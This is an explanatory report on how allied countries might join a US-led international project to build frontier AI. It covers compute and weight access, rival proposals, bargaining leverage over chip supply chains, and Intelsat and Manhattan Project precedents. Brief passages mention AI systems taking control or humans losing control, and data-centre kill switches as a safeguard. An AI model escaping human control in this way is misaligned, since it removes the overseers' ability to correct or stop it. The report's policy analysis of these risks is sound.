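# How other countries would take part in an international AI project led by the United States

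## What a US-led international AI project would be, and the roles open to other countries

A US-led international AI project is a proposed programme in which the United States would lead several governments in sponsoring and overseeing the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No such project exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted several versions, one of which includes the text of a treaty. The more detailed drafts aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people.

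Other countries could take part in very different ways. One government might hold a veto over the release of a model, another might sell chips to the project, and a third might only pay to use the finished model.

### Compute, weights and API access

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Developers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, to train GPT-4. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would need tens of millions of top-end chips, 5 gigawatts of electricity (about what a city of a million people draws) and hundreds of billions of dollars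 in investment.

Sums of that size are one reason for governments to consider a shared project. Another is that no country makes the chips alone. American firms such as Nvidia design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, and the supply chain also includes ASML in the Netherlands and companies in Japan and South Korea.

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run, copy or alter the model. With API access, a user sends requests over a network and gets answers back, but the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor, restrict or end the use. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards.

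Belfield compares the choice between API access and weights to the nuclear fuel trade, in which a central plant enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. An AI project could likewise train a model centrally and pass the weights to a licensed company or agency in each partner country, which would adapt the model and offer API access at home. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous new capabilities. A country with only API access depends on the provider's continued goodwill, whereas a country with the weights and its own data centres could keep using the model during a dispute, though the model would slowly go out of date.

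### Three arrangements easily mistaken for such a project

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets two conditions for an international project in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026): several governments must sponsor it, and they must "meaningfully" oversee it. Oversight is the harder condition to meet, and it distinguishes an international project from similar projects.

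Today, private companies develop AI under national regulation. A government may test models, set rules or delay a release, but the companies raise the money, choose what to train and own the weights. A foreign government deals with them as a customer or as the regulator of its own market. Companies would also have a large role in an international project, since both Forethought and Belfield would have firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic do much of the building. The project would differ from today's arrangement in who has the final say over what those firms build.

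A project run by the United States alone has had some official backing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, set out the safeguards such a programme would need, which are mostly domestic, such as a board with binding authority from Congress, internal auditors, and protection for whistleblowers. Foreign states appear mainly as adversaries to watch and negotiate with. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object to the whole approach because a race to AGI could end in a rival's victory, in war, or in humans losing control of the AI. A national project also doesn't become international just because other countries help. Britain and Canada gave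 research and scientists to the original Manhattan Project, but Belfield notes that they had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

A treaty that only limits AI commits governments not to build certain systems, without requiring them to build anything together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an example. A joint project may follow such a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a global halt and leaves open whether a single collaborative project should come after it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global project as one possible way out of a treaty, but warns that the project could become powerful relative to any one signatory. A joint project may also come with a treaty that limits AI. Members of Forethought's project, for example, would have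 to give up their own large training runs.

### Earlier ideas and the two main proposals

A joint project has usually been called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory whose members pool money for machines that few of them could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three things the name can mean: a body that lends computing resources to any large research project, one that trains frontier models, and one that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine. Only the second resembles the project discussed here. But Belfield, a co-author of that paper, later called the comparison with CERN seriously flawed. CERN does science with little military use and has included geopolitical adversaries, while frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset and a target for spies.

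In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a highly secure facility, isolated from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore, and share the benefits among all signatories. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that amount, so the limit was well below the compute used to train models that companies were already selling. The paper explicitly left aside whether governments would agree to the plan. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), policymakers paid less attention to the idea of an international consortium than to an American Manhattan Project.

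Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026, tries to design a project that Washington might accept. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Nine founding members would sign first: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would buy equity, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP. Washington would hold a small majority of the votes and could settle most matters alone. A few major decisions would need wider consent, including the limits on what values developers may train into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The paper's definition of AGI is unusually demanding, because the AI must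 also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

Belfield's proposal, which dates from September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025, is for a US-led allied public-private partnership. The US government, allied democracies and leading companies would pool money for a very large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model on it. They would begin with a pilot and build bigger clusters only if it went well. The allies would contribute chips, talent and electricity, but would most likely get no votes. Belfield expects the US government to notify and consult them and then decide, and cites the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners share costs and receive different tiers of access. The allies could protect their interests by objecting and, if that failed, withdrawing.

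Allies in this position may not have any real oversight. Belfield argues that the project would have to act in ways most of them could accept, or they would leave. That seems right while the project still needs their money and machines. Once the cluster has been built in the United States and the model exists, Washington would lose much less if they left. A vote on deployment would still matter then, but only if Washington honoured it, so Forethought also proposes physical safeguards, such as kill switches in the data centres that every founding member's leadership can access.

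The two plans differ partly because they follow different precedents. The F-35 is a weapon, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from the view that AGI will probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones, which makes a jointly owned utility the natural comparison. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that if partners have real influence over only a few decisions, the project keeps most of the benefits of being international and is less likely to become bureaucratic.

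Both plans are sketches by outside researchers, who present them that way. Forethought describes its series as closer to work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further. Belfield's ranking of private, national and allied projects on seven properties is based on judgement rather than measurement. It puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility.

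### The roles, from most influence to least

Between them the proposals leave room for six roles.

| Role | What the country gives | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Co-governing partner | Money, and acceptance of the project's limits on its own AI work | Votes or vetoes over some decisions, a share of profits, access to the models |
| Consulted partner | Money, talent or equipment | A hearing before decisions, some access to the models, no formal say |
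| Supplier or host | Chips, chipmaking machines, electricity or sites | Payment, and whatever access it can bargain for |
| Country in good standing | Observance of the limits on AI training, open to checks | API access, trade in AI products, possibly a share of profits |
| Constrained participant | Limits on its own AI work, and inspection | Evidence of what the project is doing, and benefits that depend on compliance |
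| Excluded state | Nothing | Nothing, and possibly the loss of chips and AI-related trade |

The order follows formal influence, which can differ from real influence. A supplier that can withhold a machine nobody else makes may have more influence than a consulted partner that contributes only money. Forethought would make the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea founding members because they are essential to making chips. But being an essential supplier does not always secure a place. Forethought leaves Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips, out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

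The two plans differ on membership for rivals such as China. Forethought would encourage China to become a non-founding member, under the same restrictions on training as everyone else. Belfield thinks adversaries are unlikely to be invited because of the risk of espionage, and would offer them arms-control-style monitoring from outside the project. A country can also stay outside the project and receive benefits if it is in good standing. In Forethought's plan, this means its government has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member, by cyber means or otherwise.

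### The position in December 2026

American companies lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. The gap may be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three American developers at the frontier, with dozens of strong Chinese developers behind them.

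Many Chinese models are also free to download. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that they were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, though it attributes much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. In a comparison from the first half of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country were about four months behind the best closed ones. A country that stayed out of an American project would therefore still have access to capable AI, though not to the most capable models.

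The US government steers its AI companies without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, which the president could not have imposed without statutory authority, according to the legal journal Just Security. Soon afterwards, the administration put two Anthropic models under export controls, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts. The controls included what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Foreign users of American models therefore depend on case-by-case decisions made under unpublished rules.

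The United States leads international groupings on AI, but none of them builds a model. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is a non-binding coalition on AI supply chains. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a draft warning that countries which also joined Beijing's rival framework would be shut out of the coalition. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on AI in science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), they promised to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing infrastructure. The signatories include all but three of Forethought's nine proposed founders, the exceptions being Canada, Australia and the Netherlands.

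## Why the United States would include others, and what each side can bargain with

American companies already build frontier AI without any partner government, so the case for including allies rests on what they would add that the United States couldn't buy. Allies can demand only so much before the United States prefers to go ahead alone. Both the value of including allies and how much they can demand depend on each side's outside option, meaning what a country can get if it refuses the deal.

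### The case for including others

Sharing the cost is the most obvious reason to include other countries, though in 2026 it is probably not the strongest. Writing in 2024, Belfield expected governments to borrow much of the hundreds of billions of dollars that a project would need. If several governments borrowed together, each would risk less, and lenders might charge less because they could spread the risk. But American companies have since shown that they can raise such sums themselves. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI. Forethought points out that cost also matters less the more Washington expects of the technology. Leaders who see AI as a technology like electricity will care about sharing the cost, but those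 who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that a year brings enormous leaps, will pay almost anything to control it.

The supply chain gives the United States a better reason to include other countries. Forethought suggests that a joint project could let it get first access to the best chips, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production, and get suppliers to promise not to sell to countries that aren't in good standing. But the United States already gets some of this cooperation through Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, without giving any of them a say over any AI model. A joint project would have to secure firmer commitments, such as guaranteed volumes or exclusive sales, to justify giving allies the votes they would want in return.

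Researchers are scarcer than money. Forethought expects foreign researchers to become nervous about building AGI if it would leave the United States completely dominant, and thinks some of the best American researchers would hesitate to work for a government project. An international project might recruit both groups. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who were born abroad and now work in California, so it is a poor measure of what allied governments control.

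Belfield and Forethought also expect a project that combines American and allied resources to have a larger lead over its rivals. The lead matters because developers who are a year ahead can stop for three months to test a dangerous model, which they probably couldn't do if they were only a month ahead. This assumes that allied resources would otherwise go elsewhere or lie idle. The more American companies already buy the best allied chips and hire the best allied researchers, the less a treaty adds to the lead.

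Including other countries could also make the project more legitimate, though this benefit is harder to measure. If several elected governments oversee the project, more people may accept its decisions, and no single leader can easily turn the AI against opponents at home or abroad. Forethought argues that each member would insist on checks because it would fear losing power to the others. A president who wants to act freely would see those checks as a drawback, so the legitimacy argument seems more likely to persuade Congress and the public than the White House.

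Belfield adds that rivals would have less to fear from a joint project. One national leader could secretly decide on a surprise attack using advanced AI, but could hardly persuade a group of allied governments and companies to join in secret. A joint project would also have to tell its members when a training run begins and how much compute it uses, and could share some of that information with rivals to reassure them. This argument is in some tension with the one about a larger lead, because a rival that worries less about a surprise attack might still worry a great deal about falling permanently behind a coalition that controls the best chips.

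### The case against, and Belfield's ranking

Including partners would slow decisions down. If every member had to agree, any one of them could block a decision, and under majority voting the others could outvote the United States. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to incompetent decisions that result in AI systems taking control. Both plans avoid most of these problems by leaving ordinary decisions to the United States, but that also gives allies less reason to join.

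Belfield concedes that a US government might refuse to give any other state access to advanced AI or its benefits. It would then have to carry out a more expensive and difficult project on its own.

Including other countries carries a security risk, because each additional government adds people who know something worth stealing. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, and Belfield thinks he was perhaps the most important of the project's spies. But others, including the Rosenbergs, were American, so a ban on foreigners would not have kept the bomb secret. The United States also shares highly sensitive intelligence with the other members of the Five Eyes group (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which suggests that it can trust some partners with secrets. Belfield proposes that American security agencies protect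 the clusters.

Belfield summed up the choice by ranking private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race with rivals | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of conflict | Allied | Private | National |
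| Low risk of misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These ranks are one author's judgement on a question that divides researchers. They don't show how large the differences are, so the allied project might be much safer than the national one or only slightly safer. Adding up the ranks also requires deciding how much each property matters. Someone who cared most about theft would choose the national project based on this table. The allied project's last place on feasibility could outweigh all five of its first places, because its safety and legitimacy don't matter if it never starts.

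### What allies hold, and whether they could use it

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) defines a chokepoint as a key technology, or a point in a supply chain, that someone can disrupt or exploit. US allies hold several. According to Brookings, the American industry depends on lithography systems, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But a threat to withhold these supplies is credible only if Washington believes the ally would carry it out despite the harm to itself.

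The Netherlands appears to have the strongest bargaining position, but its threats would be weak in practice. ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and Forethought describes its place in the supply chain as currently irreplaceable. But if the Netherlands cut off only plants in the United States, TSMC would keep producing chips in Taiwan. To stop that production, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan as well, at great cost to ASML. Machines already installed would also keep running for as long as parts and servicing lasted. A threat to sell to China instead would be even weaker, because American export rules cover some equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. Washington could use those rules to obstruct a sale to China, though not to force a sale to an American chipmaker.

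An embargo by Taiwan could do the most damage in the shortest time, but Taiwan is the ally least able to attempt one. Belfield notes that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons, and Belfield finds both options doubtful. South Korea has the same problem. Its firms lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor, but the American company Micron makes it too. Japan's materials are important to every chipmaker, but factories keep stocks, so a Japanese embargo would take time to have any effect, and Washington could use that time to apply pressure over defence.

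The two main proposals disagree about how much the United States needs other countries' electricity. Belfield says it needs the cheap and plentiful supply in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Forethought thinks electricity generally costs less in the United States than in other likely founding countries, and that Americans could expand supply more easily. If Forethought is right, allies could still help the project by supplying power, but threatening to withhold it would give them little leverage.

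Allied governments could also forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against people who have settled in the United States, and some would change citizenship rather than come home. Attracting researchers back would probably work better than a ban. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries and an inspiring public project could persuade many to return.

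Market access is the only form of pressure that has worked on American technology companies. Brookings observes that large American firms have already changed their behaviour to keep selling in Europe, and companies that spend $700 billion a year need customers abroad. If Europe restricted that access, its own users would suffer. Abecassis and colleagues write that a country that adopts foreign AI becomes dependent on it, while a country that limits its use may fall behind economically and militarily.

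The United States is likely to retaliate even if allies only try to build some capacity of their own. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contract terms, use security relationships to discourage participation, or invoke Section 232, which allows trade restrictions on national security grounds. It advises allies not to use their supplies as leverage at all.

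Forethought acknowledges that many such threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and expected to lose all power without a share in it. It is plausible that they would become more willing to threaten supplies, but those threats would weaken over the same period because the United States would already own more of the chips it needed. Allies may therefore become willing to use their chokepoints only when it is too late for this to work.

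### A rival project without the United States

Allies could also threaten to build frontier AI themselves. Belfield imagines a project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. He calls this very much a second-best option, since the allies would rather join an American project. But even an unsuccessful attempt would divert supplies and slow the United States relative to China, so the US government would have a reason to prevent it.

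Abecassis and colleagues propose a fuller plan, in which mid-sized economies would pool computing, data and talent. They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. A group of rich countries could afford that once, but to stay at the frontier they would have to keep paying for research and new clusters. The projections already look low compared with what American companies are spending. Brookings thinks even an effort confined to industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions.

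The allies also start with few chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 American AI computing power was equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, about 7% as much. New clusters often depend on American suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese venture to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so Washington could delay a project meant to reduce Japan's dependence.

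Abecassis and colleagues reply that the allies need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France produced models not far behind the leaders for less money, and an allied project could bet on new methods or on unusually reliable AI. The two companies are better evidence that allies could follow closely than that they could lead. Following closely would still be useful, because the allies would have their own models to fall back on if the United States cut off access.

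European governments once considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology. Today's allies are in a stronger position, but their strongest plan for a rival AI project depends on East Asian chipmakers, whose governments have the most to lose by angering the United States. It seems credible that Europe and Canada could build a project that trails the frontier, but not that the allies could match the American project, at least at present levels of spending.

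### A bargaining example

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much these outside options matter. Suppose a joint project is worth a total of 100 to its members. Alone, the United States would get 80 and the allies 5, so cooperation creates a surplus of 15. If the two sides split that surplus equally, each gets 7.5 more than it would have alone, which gives the United States 87.5 and the allies 12.5.

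Now suppose the allies can jointly withhold chips, machines and materials and keep them for their own project. Working separately, the United States would then get only 60 and the allies 10. The surplus rises to 30 and each side takes 15, so the allies receive 25, double their previous share, without carrying out the threat.

With an equal split, the allies always receive 50 points plus half the difference between their outside option and the American one. So of the 12.5 points they gained, 10 came from making the American outside option worse and only 2.5 from improving their own. The table adds two cases in which the threat is weaker.

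| Case | US outside option | Allies' outside option | US share | Allies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies withhold nothing | 80 | 5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Allies can withhold supplies together | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| As above, but American plants or stocks make up half the loss | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Allies can withhold supplies, but Washington can retaliate | 60 | −10 | 85 | 15 |

The negative number stands for losses outside AI, such as tariffs or a weaker defence guarantee. Retaliation would also hurt the United States, so the true American figure would be somewhat below 60 and the allies would recover part of what they lost.

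Allies who bargain separately can lose most of what they would gain by bargaining together. Suppose eight of them bargain together and share the 25 points equally, about 3.1 each. This reduces Washington's share from 87.5 to 75. Washington could offer one important supplier 5 points to leave the group and, if that ended the embargo, still keep 82.5. The supplier would receive about 6.6, its ordinary share of 1.6 plus the 5, which is twice what it would get by staying. Where two countries make the same part, each also knows that Washington can turn to the other. Nobody can replace ASML, so the Netherlands could hold out alone, but it would also face the retaliation alone.

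For this reason, Forethought wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before they open talks with Washington. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge likewise recommends small, focused coalitions whose members use their chokepoints to bargain jointly. Members would have to agree early on how to compensate any country that Washington singled out for punishment. If members start announcing private supply deals during the talks, the coalition is probably already failing.

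New chip plants in the United States would strengthen its bargaining position by making it better able to manage without a deal. In 2024, Belfield thought it was unclear how far American subsidies would succeed, and expected TSMC to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Plants in the United States would still need Dutch machines and Japanese materials, so they would weaken Taiwan's bargaining position much more than that of the Netherlands.

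Chips that American companies have already bought weaken every ally's bargaining position, since an embargo can't take them back. An ally can withhold only the next generation of chips, and that matters little if the current one is enough to reach AGI. The allies therefore need to agree on votes and access before they promise deliveries. A government that lets its firms sign long supply contracts before settling its own terms gives up much of its bargaining power.

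The example also assumes that the allies would certainly carry out their threat, but in practice Washington would have to estimate how likely that was. If it saw a one-in-five chance that the allies would cut its outside option from 80 to 60, its expected loss would be 4 points, so giving up 2 points in a concession would be worthwhile. Forethought likewise argues that if allies ask for little, their threats need not be very credible. Washington might still refuse if it expected one concession to bring further demands.

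### What allies are trying instead

No allied government has threatened an embargo to win a place in a US-led AI project. Most are trying to improve their alternatives to joining, or to secure separate terms.

The largest public effort is the European Union's InvestAI, a plan announced in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for AI. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them. Brookings reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from investors. If all seven were built with €30 billion in total, each would have about €4.3 billion, or $5 billion. That is less than the $5.7 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster in 2026, and less than half of their figure for 2027. They also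 expected five gigafactories to be running in 2027, which looks doubtful because the tender opened only in mid-2026. Two other obstacles are that member states compete to host the machines and that the EU's long-term budget requires unanimity.

Brookings recommends a narrower approach it calls "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing infrastructure, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who operates the AI, and commit to buying from one another. In the terms of the example, this raises the allies' outside option without changing the American one. They would gain less in a negotiation than by threatening an embargo, but would also be less likely to provoke retaliation.

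The United States may still object. The State Department's draft letter about Pax Silica rules out any "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, and it does not name China. Brookings points out that this wording could cover an allied project that has nothing to do with China. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it.

Companies are also joining forces. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) presents a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the defence institute RUSI, proposes a British-Canadian partnership on putting AI to use, which is much cheaper than building it at the frontier.

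In other strategies, each country bargains on its own. The foreign policy institute Chatham House suggests that countries trade their specialised capabilities to frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. It also thinks that for many mid-sized countries the most coherent choice is to align deliberately with one superpower. Each such deal may make sense for the country that signs it, but together these deals make a common front harder to build.

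In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States, and in the same speech he pressed for global AI rules, which President Trump rejects (Stan 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have reason to be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

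If governments adopted the compact, countries outside a US-led project would learn more about what its developers were doing, though the compact would not build any AI or give Britain a vote over an American model. This would modestly improve their alternative to joining the project, without requiring them to withhold anything. But Britain starts from a difficult position. As recently as September, all the G20's members backed an American approach that prefers existing regulators to new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain's main asset in these talks is its AI Security Institute's expertise in testing frontier models, which Burnham has offered to other countries and to the companies themselves.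 The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

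## What earlier US-led projects gave their partners

The United States has shared important technology with its allies before, on widely varying terms. Members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, received votes and part-ownership. In 1943 Britain received a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, but it lost most of its access to the technology within three years. Partners in the F-35 fighter programme, which began in 2001, received influence and technical data according to how much they paid. Forethought models its AI project on Intelsat and Belfield compares his to the F-35, so these two earlier projects are evidence of what allies could expect from those plans.

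### Intelsat

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a global system of communications satellites. The country was behind in the space race but ahead in this technology. Forethought describes two other motives. The administration wanted to bring satellite links to developing countries to win them over from the Soviet Union. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, from building a private network that served only rich countries.

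In August 1962 Congress authorized a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a satellite communications system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the general public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. No ally had seriously pressed the United States to share the project. The US government committed to an international system before consulting any ally, and with little idea of how such a system would work.

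American officials decided within a month to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poorer countries would demand one vote each. European governments, which had cable and radio networks to protect, bargained as a bloc. The United States insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The negotiators reached an agreement in August 1964, two years after the American law, partly by making the terms temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control at first in return for a promise to renegotiate later.

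Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which was based on its expected use of the system. Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1%, but this appears to be a slip for 61.0%. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 countries whose shares total exactly 100 with the United States at 61.0. When other countries joined, every founding member's share shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could take no more than 17% in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61.0, or 50.6%, which is still a majority. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

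| Members | Votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

The governing committee tried to act unanimously. When it couldn't, a simple majority was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could win those alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, the United States also needed the support of other members who together held at least 12.5 votes. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the charges for use, contracts above $500,000 and COMSAT's fee.

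Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5 of the 12.5 votes Washington needed from its partners, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. Britain, France or Germany could each provide that many alone, so the Europeans could block a decision only if all three and most of the smaller states voted together. Their veto was also temporary on the design, budget, contracts and launches of the first global system, the matters most likely to delay it. If the committee had not agreed on one of these after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes, and the United States could go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone.

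New members could weaken the European veto further. If newcomers ever held their full 17 votes, they could supply the 12.5 that Washington needed from other members, without any founding ally. An ally that negotiates a blocking share in an AI project should therefore work out how much power that share will give it after the membership grows. Intelsat's membership grew quickly. The UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Algeria, Cameroon, India and Indonesia among the eventual parties.

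Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have pushed both sides to compromise, or the allies may have seen little point in forcing votes they would lose. The unanimity is therefore weak evidence that the allies had much influence.

COMSAT managed the whole system and, as the American signatory, also held the American votes, which gave it a majority on the committee that supervised it. The other members had some protection, because the committee could not approve COMSAT's fee or its larger contracts without some of their votes.

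Members paid in proportion to their shares. The treaty estimated the cost of the system at $200 million, of which the United States owed $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican, the smallest member, $100,000. If costs went above the estimate, a member could decline to pay more, but its share would shrink as others paid in its place. A total above $300 million required a special conference.

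In exchange, the members owned the satellites jointly and earned a return on their investment from user charges. Their companies could bid for contracts, but the treaty favoured spreading the work among members only where bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. Members could also use inventions from the project's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make or use equipment for the system itself. The treaty excluded inventions concerning launchers, because the rockets that put satellites into orbit could also carry nuclear warheads. From 1965 the United States refused to launch communications satellites for anyone except Intelsat, which made it harder for a dissatisfied member to build its own system.

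The promised renegotiation took place, but it finished late. The members had aimed for permanent terms to take effect by January 1970. Talks opened in 1969, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise behind the final text. The new agreement took effect only in February 1973, and the delay prolonged American control because the interim terms applied until then. The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979, and set out a procedure for members to create separate regional systems.

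These were large concessions, but allies gained their larger say only after Washington had made the most important choices about the technology. AT&T had worked on satellites in medium orbits, which were closer to ready but needed expensive ground stations. The US government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because these worked with simpler stations that poorer countries could afford. The system used the government's preferred design and reached every continent in 1969. In an AI project, the equivalent early choices would include what values to train into the models and when to deploy them.

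Intelsat served its members well for many years. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, while the rival Soviet system stayed small. Regional satellites and then undersea fibre-optic cables took away much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### The atomic bomb and the Quebec Agreement

British and American scientists shared atomic research early in the Second World War, but the exchange had broken down by February 1943. That month, Winston Churchill asked Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's assistant, to resume cooperation, according to the US State Department's *List of papers* on the wartime conferences. In August, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on new terms in Quebec. According to the text reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2023), they promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each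 other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement also recorded that the United States was bearing far more of the expense, because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would have been wasteful.

A Combined Policy Committee supervised the arrangement. Canada had a representative on it, as a letter from Churchill confirms (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Belfield's statement that Britain and Canada had no part in decisions therefore understates their formal rights. Britain also had a veto over the use of the bomb. The only time it exercised that right, in July 1945, it consented to dropping the bomb on Japan, and there is little sign that the need to ask changed American plans.

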